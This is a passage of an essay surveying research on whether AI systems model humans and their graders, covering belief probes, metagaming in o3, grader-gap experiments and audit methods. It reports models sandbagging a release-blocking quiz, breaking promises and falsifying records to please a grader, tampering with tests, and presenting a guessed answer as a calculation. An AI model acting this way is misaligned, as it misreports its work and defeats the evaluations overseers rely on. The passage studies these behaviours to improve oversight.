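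Later papers relaxed some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe their whole environment. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate must be below 0.5 and the estimate is less precise.

Real agents are also much better at some goals than at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, for a class of simple agents, every imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They suggest certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. With the numbers from the engineer example and n = 100, their limit on the error is about 0.03 instead of 0.07. But the examiner needs to know a transition's true probability to certify it.

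The theorem can apply to people in a limited way. If the engineer is part of the environment and the robot needs her for its goals, the theorem covers how she responds, just as it would cover a door that sometimes sticks. But the result is a table of what she does in each situation, which is a behavioural predictor. The basic theorem would cover how the robot's actions change her beliefs only if her beliefs were part of the state the robot sees. Letting the robot see less of the state doesn't fully solve this, because two accounts of her mind that predict the same behaviour in every situation fit the robot's choices equally well.

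The theorem also doesn't imply that every capable agent models people. An agent that achieves difficult goals in a world of pipes and valves must know about those, but it needn't know about people. A merely good agent may also miss rare events, such as the engineer panicking once in 10,000 calls. Lu and colleagues' approach seems more useful here, because an examiner could certify an agent's knowledge of machinery and then check separately whether it knows how a guard reacts to a phone call.

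Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof shows only that the agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

Researchers who can look inside a system can search for the belief directly. They usually do this with a probe. If x is a list of numbers from the system's internal activity, a simple probe computes

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x · θ + b)))

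where training sets the weights θ and the constant b. The probe might learn to answer "Does Tom think the keys are in the bowl?" from a few hundred labelled stories.

Some of these stories must be about false beliefs. If Tom is always right about where his keys are, we can't distinguish a probe that detects the keys' location from one that detects his belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Zhu and colleagues, therefore used two labels for each story, one for what the main character believes and one for what an all-knowing observer would believe. Simple probes could read both from the activity of language models.

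Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, did something similar with models that process both video and text. In their short videos, two characters move between three rooms on a small grid, and a closed door stops a character from seeing what happens on the other side. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the input. Probes on many heads in the middle and later layers could distinguish a character's view from the all-knowing one, but probes on heads in the first layers could not. In one particularly sensitive head, the four combinations of the two labels formed separate clusters.

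But a powerful enough probe might itself compute Tom's belief from activity that encodes only the words of the story. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether a world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which concerned grammar rather than beliefs, proposes a way to check whether a probe has memorised its labels. The method is to train the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random but consistently. For example, a researcher might label every story about keys "red" and every story about a flower "blue". Nobody expects the model to represent these colours, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them.

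selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that is 95% accurate on beliefs and 90% accurate on colours has a selectivity of 5 points, so its success may reflect the probe's own power. If it were only 55% accurate on colours, its 95% on beliefs would be much more impressive.

Random labels don't catch every mistake. A probe that seems to detect belief might instead detect whether the character was in the room, or whether *any* record is out of date. Tsvilodub and colleagues included stories about outdated records as controls in their experiments. In one, a bus company changes its timetable, but the old printed copies are still around. Answering a question about the printed timetable requires distinguishing it from the real departure times, just as one distinguishes Tom's belief from where the keys really are, but no mind is involved. A supposed belief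 probe that also responds to old timetables is probably detecting something more general than belief.

Bortoletto and colleagues combined probes with control tasks in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024). They found that larger models and models with further training represented other people's beliefs better, and the control tasks suggested that this result didn't come only from the probes themselves. However, the representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so a probe that works on one set of prompts may detect nothing on another, even though the story and Tom's belief are the same. Researchers should therefore try many wordings before reporting that a system has no representation of beliefs.

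### Changing the belief

A probe can be right about Tom's belief while the system ignores what the probe has found. To find out, researchers change the activity and ask the system about Tom again. One question isn't enough. Suppose the keys are in the drawer, Tom thinks they are in the bowl, and the researchers change the activity that seems to stand for his belief so that it now stands for "coat". The answers depend on what the activity really stands for:

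| What the activity stands for | Where will Tom look? | What will he tell a friend? | Where are the keys? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom's belief | Coat | Coat | Drawer |
| A prediction of where Tom will look | Coat | Bowl | Drawer |
| The real location of the keys | Bowl | Bowl | Coat |
| The next word of the answer | Coat | Coat | Coat |

The researchers couldn't have distinguished Tom's belief from two of the other possibilities by asking only where he would look. The same method can test whether a system acts on what it believes about its grader.

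Some interventions are too imprecise to fill in such a table. Zhu and colleagues found that changing the activity their probes had identified strongly affected how well the models answered questions about beliefs. Li and colleagues improved their models' answers by shifting the most sensitive heads in the direction their probes associated with correct statements about the character's view. Both results suggest that the activity matters. But pushing a model towards correct answers, unlike replacing "bowl" with "coat", might only strengthen a general tendency to pick the right option.

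*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and colleagues, reports a more precise experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model read stories in which two characters each change one of two objects, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The researchers copied selected parts of the model's activity on one story into its activity on another, then checked whether the answer changed as their account of the mechanism predicted.

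For example, suppose Tom fills a jug with milk and Mia fills a flask with tea. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers a question about what Tom thinks is in the jug in roughly this way:

1. As it reads, it gives each character, object and drink a label for its place in the order. Tom, the jug and the milk are all "first" of their kind.
2. At the word "milk", it stores the labels for Tom and the jug together with the label for the milk.
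3. When the question mentions Tom and the jug, it looks back for the record with matching labels and retrieves the drink's label.
4. It uses that label to look back again, this time for the word "milk" itself, and gives this as the answer.

If the story adds that Tom can see Mia, the model creates another label that links the two, and uses it to fetch information about what Mia did and to update what Tom believes.

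This differs slightly from a belief tracker with a ready-made entry for Tom, because the model keeps records of who did what and works out Tom's belief from them when needed. Kirsh would probably call this less explicit than an entry the model can read directly, although it takes only a few steps. The records can still differ between characters, and changing them changes the prediction, so in these stories the model has at least a simple explicit model of a mind. But the stories are very simple, and the experiment doesn't show that the model does the same with a real user who hints at what she thinks over a long conversation.

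Most of this machinery isn't specific to minds. A program could use the same kind of labels to record which parcel went to which address. Only the step that depends on who can see whom is closely related to beliefs, and even that step could be a rule about sight lines.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the parts of a language model that handle beliefs are also used for other social reasoning, such as recognising irony or understanding what someone implies. Across 48 models, those better at questions about mental states also tended to be better at questions about implied meaning (correlation 0.68). In 20 of the models, they then found the units (individual numbers in the model's internal activity) whose responses differed most between stories about mental states and control stories. They set these units, up to 1% of the model's total, to zero and tested the model again. For comparison,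 they did the same with an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story.

Removing the units that responded to mental states made the models worse at questions about both mental states and implied meaning, and by more than removing the comparison units did. It did not clearly damage performance on tests of general language ability. This supports the idea that the two kinds of social reasoning share machinery, but the evidence is modest. On the scale of the statistical analysis, accuracy on mental-state questions fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than when the comparison units were removed. The results also did not show that understanding of implied meaning suffered more than general language ability.

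Setting units to zero is a crude method because it can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that expecting an agent to adapt consistently when someone changes its internal picture of the world comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, which would make the reasoning circular. This concern matters most when the result is negative. If a system's answers about Tom all change together and its answer about the keys stays the same, that is good evidence of a belief variable. If the answers don't fit together, the system may still have a belief variable that it uses badly, or the researchers may have changed only one of several copies of it.

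Tsvilodub and colleagues found that removing the units also hurt entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box, about as much as it hurt performance on the social questions. Together with the labels that Prakash and colleagues found, this suggests that language models may track beliefs largely with the same mechanisms they use to track objects. If so, an AI that had learned only to track parts in a warehouse might already have much of what it needs to track what Tom knows. It would still lack the rules that connect what people see with what they believe and do, but these may not take many examples to learn.

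## Measuring whether a system acts on beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test whether a language model uses its representation of Tom's belief by changing the representation and asking about Tom again. They can run a similar test for the grader, the program that scores the model's work, by checking whether the model behaves differently when it believes the grader rewards something else. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a method for doing this. It is probably the best-developed measurement of an overseer model so far. The work followed the discovery that OpenAI's o3 had written more and more about graders as its training went on.

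### Metagaming

o3 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this reasoning during a stretch of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. They found a growing amount of "metagaming". In tabletop games, this means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what your character does. In an AI system, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the story in the task.

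Suppose the story puts the model in charge of a mine's safety records, and one reading is over the limit. Reasoning about what the mine inspector will do stays within the story, but reasoning about how a program will score the report is metagaming, even if no such program exists.

Metagaming includes the suspicion of being in a safety test. Over this stretch of training, o3 went from writing down that suspicion in 2% of safety tests to 20.6%. The rate stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, but metagaming as a whole increased on both the safety tests and the engineering tasks. Metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it wrote more. The model also searched more often for a grader in the files it could reach.

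Safety training then had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A programming task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| A quiz on which a high score blocks the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
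| Records that show a reading over the limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the quiz, the misaligned action was to do badly on purpose. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya changed the instructions so that a low score would block the release, the model's awareness of being evaluated no longer rose over training. So the model seems to reason about being evaluated mostly when doing so could affect what it should do.

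Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two figures come from different models, so they aren't comparable.

The last row of the table would be very good news if o3 learned to keep honest records for honest reasons and no longer needed to think about scoring. But o3 may instead have learned to stop writing such thoughts down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which had happened.

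Written reasoning is also unreliable evidence in other ways. o3 came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers discovered this only by reading many transcripts. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything related to safety or evaluation. When it did something misaligned, the researchers often couldn't tell why from its reasoning. Counting a model's remarks about graders therefore doesn't show how much its beliefs about them affect its behaviour.

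### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a copy of o3 saved late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data alongside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

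Reward-seeking resembles Christiano's instrumental policy but covers actions as well as answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, explains that reward-seeking also differs from metagaming, because a model can write a lot about its grader and still do what the user wants.

Reward-seeking is usually hard to see because graders mostly reward what users want. Researchers could tell a model in the prompt that its grader and its users disagree, but models can recognise this as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users were said to prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

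They chose matters of taste, where neither option is wrong. For example, a programmer who wants to build a list in the language Python can write a loop or a more compact "list comprehension". The experiment goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions but users prefer loops.
2. A language model turns the description into thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for the grader and as many for the users.
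3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each writes comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and the users like but never show an AI system complying, since the model might simply imitate that.

Early experiments failed because the documents covered only one party's preference. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might write what the grader prefers because it assumes users prefer it too. Stating in the documents that the other party has the opposite preference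 rules out this explanation.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(f, when the grader prefers f and the other party doesn't) − rate(f, when the other party prefers f and the grader doesn't)

Here f is one of the two styles, such as comprehensions. Four made-up models show what the result can mean:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
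| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A large positive gap is informative, but a gap of zero is ambiguous. The measure can't distinguish a model that always acts on its beliefs about the grader, like the last one in the table, from a model that has no such beliefs.

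Højmark and colleagues average over different styles using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of percentages. The first model's gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where percentages have little room to change. A rise from 1% to 5% adds 1.65 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds only 0.16.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

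Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. Besides comprehensions, they used the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. They compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and expected the law to matter least. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

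On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the first and last checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main task sets.

Later checkpoints might just be better at learning from documents. The small changes in the other comparisons don't rule this out by themselves, because a model that responded more strongly to everyone would still show no gap between two parties that influenced it equally. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents, and neither accounted for the increase. However, the increase comes from a single training run, and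 most of the tasks were short and fairly simple.

Another experiment tested a more serious behaviour than a preference for double quotation marks, which would harm nobody. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use an editing tool it needed to complete its programming task.

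| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests, then made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity. They found the same pattern in the test about falsifying records, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

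The late checkpoint sided with the grader both times, so the 9% doesn't mean that it had become honest. In that condition, the model kept its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the version in which the grader rewards honesty would have been reassured.

Højmark and colleagues tested these checkpoints before any safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used. But they show that a model can behave well in a test because of what it believes about the grader.

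### Checking the method on models with known aims

The measurement is hard to check when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, so Højmark and colleagues also tried it on models whose aims they knew something about.

Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. This is an example of reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A reward hacker might know only one trick and have no general interest in graders, but one that hacks in many situations is more likely to be a reward-seeker. These are the average grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems:

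| Model | Original version | Reward hacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the trick the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to please graders. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more than Kimi had. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and Kimi, which comes from another company, may not treat that grader as its own, which could explain part of the difference in gaps between the two models.

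The other check used three versions of gpt-oss-120b. Højmark and colleagues had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time, and the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

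Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked less well than the other two kinds. They may be right, but a check loses some of its value if researchers can attribute a wrong answer to a flaw in the model being tested. The method did detect that the trained model favoured users more than the original did. It therefore seems more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model favours most.

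### Using a belief and having one

The method puts a belief into the model, so it can't show what the model believed beforehand. A model that has worked out that its real grader never checks large numbers could still have a grader gap of zero, if that knowledge doesn't affect its work. Another model might know nothing about its real grader and have a large gap, because it acts on whatever it reads about graders. The second model is the bigger worry once it learns something about its real grader, since unused knowledge doesn't weaken an audit. A company that claims its system has never learned anything about its grader needs different evidence, such as a search of the system's internal activity.

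The promise experiment offers only weak evidence about what the models believed before reading the documents. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so it may already have believed this. But the early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents' discussion of honesty made the models more honest in general. That would make it hard to infer a model's earlier beliefs by comparing its behavior before and after reading.

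A fictional grader may also have a different effect from a real one. Models could usually repeat what they had learned from the documents when asked directly, but they didn't always recall it while programming. To make the beliefs easier to recall, Højmark and colleagues skipped two steps in the standard method that normally stop a model from bringing up its new beliefs everywhere, so the size of the gap depends partly on how they trained the model. They also warn that a small gap in an unfamiliar model might only mean that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs, and that more capable models may notice that someone has changed theirs.

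In these experiments the grader is a program, and scoring well with it requires no information about people. A large grader gap is therefore evidence of overseer modelling but not of human modelling.

The model's representation of the grader could also be very simple. The model acts on something like an entry for what the grader wants, which can change separately from the entry for what users want. This resembles part of an explicit model of a mind, but the entry might hold only one bit, recording whether the grader wants single or double quotation marks. The experiment doesn't show that the model can work out what its overseer would conclude from new evidence, as ARC's human simulator does.

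The method could be adapted to human overseers. For example, one copy of a summary-writing model could learn from documents that its rater, Nadia, always opens the original studies, while another learns that she never does. The documents would otherwise be the same, including their description of what she wants from a summary. If the second copy made more claims that the studies don't support, it would be acting on a belief about a person's mistakes, which is much closer to what the audit argument is about. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

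### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders that its models acquired on their own, and it reports the results in the system cards that accompany its new models. The most detailed study is in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). The researchers sampled 50 random points in the text the model wrote in each training episode and used a verbaliser to describe the model's internal activity at those points in words. Another Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader.

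They separated "nominal" awareness, in which the model only represents that something will grade its work, from "exploitative" awareness, in which it considers how the grader will see its actions. Most of the awareness they found was nominal. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in coding tasks where Anthropic already thought the model was likely to exploit an AI grader. Both kinds increased during training, nominal awareness more. The model almost never mentioned either kind in writing, and a program that monitored its written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

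A verbaliser's output is sometimes made up, so the researchers compared the results with a simpler measure. They recorded how the model's activity changed when a sentence about writing code also mentioned grading, and looked for the same change in the training episodes. This change was stronger in the episodes the verbaliser had picked out.

When they then weakened this pattern of activity, the model became less likely to describe minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, though its solutions changed little. So the model was using its representation of the grader, mostly to decide how to present its work.

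The researchers found little grader awareness in real coding sessions at Anthropic. Rewriting some training tasks to look more like real use reduced the same habits but lowered grader awareness only modestly, so something about the training tasks besides grader awareness must also encourage those habits. All of these experiments used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

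Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a July review of about one and a half million training episodes. In some of them, the model tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing what the task asked. In a separate evaluation, the model calculated the answer to an accounting question as 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed which option the answer key marked as correct, chose 3,600, and presented this as the result of its calculation.

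Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) measures how often the model mentioned a grader in writing. Excluding tasks that announced a grader, the model already mentioned one in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. The rate then stayed roughly constant, whereas o3's metagaming had increased. This may mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models think more about graders, or that this model had picked up the habit earlier. In tasks about safety and good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. In another test, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. Nobody mentioned graders, but the verbaliser's descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise.

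### Disagreement about what it means

Anthropic saw no cause for concern about the model's alignment in the June results, but it thinks too much grader awareness could affect how training carries over to real use, and it wants to keep monitoring it. It had apparently been more worried about Claude Opus 4.8 in May. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic took that model's early reasoning about grading as a sign that it might favour appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. According to the same article, the model showed grader awareness without mentioning it in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled.

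Højmark and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe the late o3 checkpoint's broken promises as a clear alignment failure and expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They agree that Anthropic measured grader awareness rather than reward-seeking itself, but think its results are consistent with the trend in o3.

The two sets of results don't really conflict. Anthropic mostly saw changes in how a model presented its code, while Højmark and colleagues gave a model without safety training a strong reason to lie. The same model could behave either way, depending on what it thinks its grader rewards.

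An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions about that model are more confident than its methods justify. Monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and Anthropic may have underestimated how often the model knew it was in a test. It also points out that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share blind spots. This objection applies to the later cards too, since Claude models decided which episodes counted as grader-aware. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

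Anthropic also acknowledges that it has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit its tasks in general. It suggests testing this by strengthening the internal activity associated with graders, instead of weakening it, and checking whether the model cheats more. The June card describes this experiment but gives no results.

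## Judging a claim that a system does not model humans

A company that says its protein-design system doesn't model humans has to show that such modelling is absent. That is harder than showing it is present, as the experiments on graders often did.

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the system does or doesn't have an explicit model of minds. Her test gives a false alarm for 5% of systems without such a model and misses 20% of systems with one. If the test finds nothing, there is still a 17% chance that the system has the model. If the test misses 70%, the chance is 42%, not much lower than before she started. In general:

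chance of a model after a clean test = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the chance before the test, m is the share of human models the test misses, and f is the false-alarm rate. To estimate m, the auditor has to run her test on systems she knows contain a human model, such as copies deliberately trained to have one. Without an estimate of m, she can conclude very little from a test that finds nothing.

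She also needs to know what the company is claiming. The company may be able to show that the system has no information about the people who will judge its designs, but it almost certainly can't show that the system has learned no patterns that exist because of people.

### Where information about people gets in

An auditor can start by listing the ways information about people could have entered the system:

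| Channel | What the protein-design system might pick up |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Biologists have paid special attention to proteins involved in disease, so a database of known proteins reflects what makes people ill |
| Design of the training environment | The simulator runs at 37 °C, the temperature of a human body |
| Task description | Patients don't want a drug that makes them drowsy |
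| Feedback | The chemist who scores the designs marks down unfamiliar ones |
| What it meets in use | A customer pastes in an email from a worried colleague |

These channels convey very different information. The simulator's temperature is a single number that nobody could use to deceive an auditor. The chemist's scores reveal a mistake that a particular judge makes, and that kind of knowledge can make audits unreliable.

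Information about humans may also enter a system through its engineers' ideas. In his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant wasn't too worried about this happening when designers took inspiration from how people make decisions. His view seems reasonable, since a general method for dividing up a problem contains little information about the person who thought of it.

It is easy to forget that a system can also receive information about people after it is built. A company might keep people out of the training data, the simulator and the scoring, then connect the finished system to its customers' inboxes. A claim that a system does not model humans should therefore specify which version of the system it covers, and with which tools and inputs.

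### Generated worlds and human data

To test Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that procedurally generated worlds make human models less likely, researchers could train one copy of a network in such a world and another on human text and video, then search both for human models. The available evidence comes from much simpler systems.

The closest comparison is from chess. Leela, which learned by playing itself, correctly predicted fewer human moves than Maia, which has a similar design but learned from human games. So training without human games left out some of what is specific to people.

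Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained networks on Othello games made up of random legal moves and on chess games that people had played online. A network could learn the rules from the Othello games, but nothing about how people play. In one experiment, they removed every chess game that contained a check. When the networks then saw a check for the first time, their top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on ordinary games. Some of these matches occur simply because the human's move was a good one, but the result shows how much a system can work out about situations that its developers removed from the training data.

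So the claim looks right about *human* models. But generated worlds may not prevent models of minds in general, because these worlds can contain other agents. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses training AIs in environments like OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which simulated players hide from and chase one another. A hider does better if it can tell what the seekers see, so it might learn to track another player's view without any human data. Hubinger worries that AIs trained in such environments might learn to cooperate with one another but not with us.

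### The task or the feedback

Shah thought that a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback, but he accepted in a discussion with Garrabrant that process-level feedback complicates this.

Suppose an AI predicts the boiling points of new liquids. If its score depends only on laboratory measurements, the feedback contains almost no information about people. Now suppose a physicist reads the AI's working and marks each step. She rewards arguments she can follow, likes tidy equations and skims long stretches of algebra. The AI can learn all this about her, even though its task is still to predict boiling points. Shah's explanation was that reasoning may have no correct standard independent of humans, so overseers have to rely on their own sense of good reasoning.

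Developers could avoid this by having people judge only results, or by using an automatic scoring rule. Both men agreed that this would defeat the purpose of the oversight proposals they were discussing, such as debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Shah said that without feedback on the arguments, debate would become something like AlphaZero, with two players just trying to win.

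Another option is to have the overseers follow a strict procedure. Donald Hobson objected that information would still leak through side channels, even if the people were only solving equations. Garrabrant accepted this in principle, but hoped the system could produce something very useful before the leaks mattered.

The boiling-point AI could get most of its information about people from the physicist's marks, whereas an AI that sells things has to learn about people no matter how its developers score it. An auditor therefore has to ask about both the task and the feedback.

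### Human concepts without humans

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to search AlphaZero's network for concepts that human chess players use, such as the balance of material, and found many of them. People and AlphaZero learned these concepts independently because the concepts help to win at chess. An auditor who counted them as a model of humans would repeat the mistake from the example of the calculator and the bookkeeper.

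Conditional mutual information would in theory exclude this overlap. In practice, it is more useful to look for things that are true of people but don't help to win. For example, a network might represent which good moves people tend to overlook, though the auditor should check that it isn't just representing which moves are hard for any player to find in limited time.

Probes can also mislead by succeeding on a system that lacks the knowledge being tested for. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training text of language models. Simple probes could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as in models trained on unfiltered text, but they had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were mostly distinguishing familiar words from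 unfamiliar ones. A probe for "text about people" might succeed for the same reason on a system that has learned nothing about people. A better test would be whether a probe can distinguish jealousy from pride.

Test questions can give false positives too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. They therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. Someone testing a system on stories about Tom and his keys could run a similar check by removing the story and keeping the question and possible answers.

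### Knowledge just below the surface

A system can fail a test completely and still be very close to passing it. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, with a matching pair of digits to show where a ring of atoms closes. Marosi and Antal trained a network on such lines, but not to predict the closing digit, and it gave that digit a probability of 0.0004. When they added the digits to its training, the probability rose to 0.36 after two training steps.

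They also have a good way to detect this kind of head start. They trained large language models on web text without training them to predict the name of a country's capital. Then they taught one model the real capitals and taught a copy a scrambled list, in which each country had the wrong capital. The scrambled list took 12 times as much data to learn as the real one. A network starting from scratch needed only 1.3 times as much data for the scrambled list. So the rest of its training had already taught the model a good deal about which capital belongs to which country.

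An auditor could adapt this method by training one copy of the protein-design system on mistakes that human reviewers really make, and another on made-up mistakes that are equally hard to avoid. If the system needed much less data to learn the real mistakes, it probably already contained information about human reviewers. If it needed about the same amount for both, that would be better evidence that it lacked such information than a low score would be.

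Marosi and Antal found that low scores on a withheld skill were a poor guide to how much data a network would need to learn it. Among networks that had scored close to the minimum, they used the scores to predict which of two would learn the skill with less data, and were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a similar network did when nothing had been withheld was right 85% of the time. Networks also needed less data to learn the skill as their general training progressed, so a finding that one version of a system lacks the skill may not apply to its successor.

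### How long removed knowledge stays removed

Developers filter training data mainly to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. Nobody has filtered out data about humans in this way, but experiments with filtering show what to expect when developers deliberately keep a model ignorant of a subject.

The most encouraging results come from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained at least two words from a list related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, without noticeably harming the models' other abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers, but the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia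 text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid safeguards added to an unfiltered model after training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got a much less encouraging result for filtering alone. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of smaller language models, then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Their own method adds an occasional step to ordinary training that makes the model *worse* at predicting medical text. These are the results for their largest models, with about a billion parameters:

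| Method | Extra surprise at correct medical answers, before retraining | Medical text needed to catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing medical documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then scrambling the model's medical knowledge after training | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

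The model that showed the least knowledge beforehand was among the easiest to restore. Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only 2 million tokens, or about 20 novels.

The two groups measured different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them, and O'Brien and colleagues tested facts. The amount of retraining matters too. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of those models' original training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data with most text about the programming language Rust removed. When retrained, it closed half of its gap to an unfiltered model with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level from scratch.

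This retraining is unnecessary if someone puts the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models did well. Similarly, a system that has never learned anything about its auditor could use a page of notes about her if it had learned enough to understand them.

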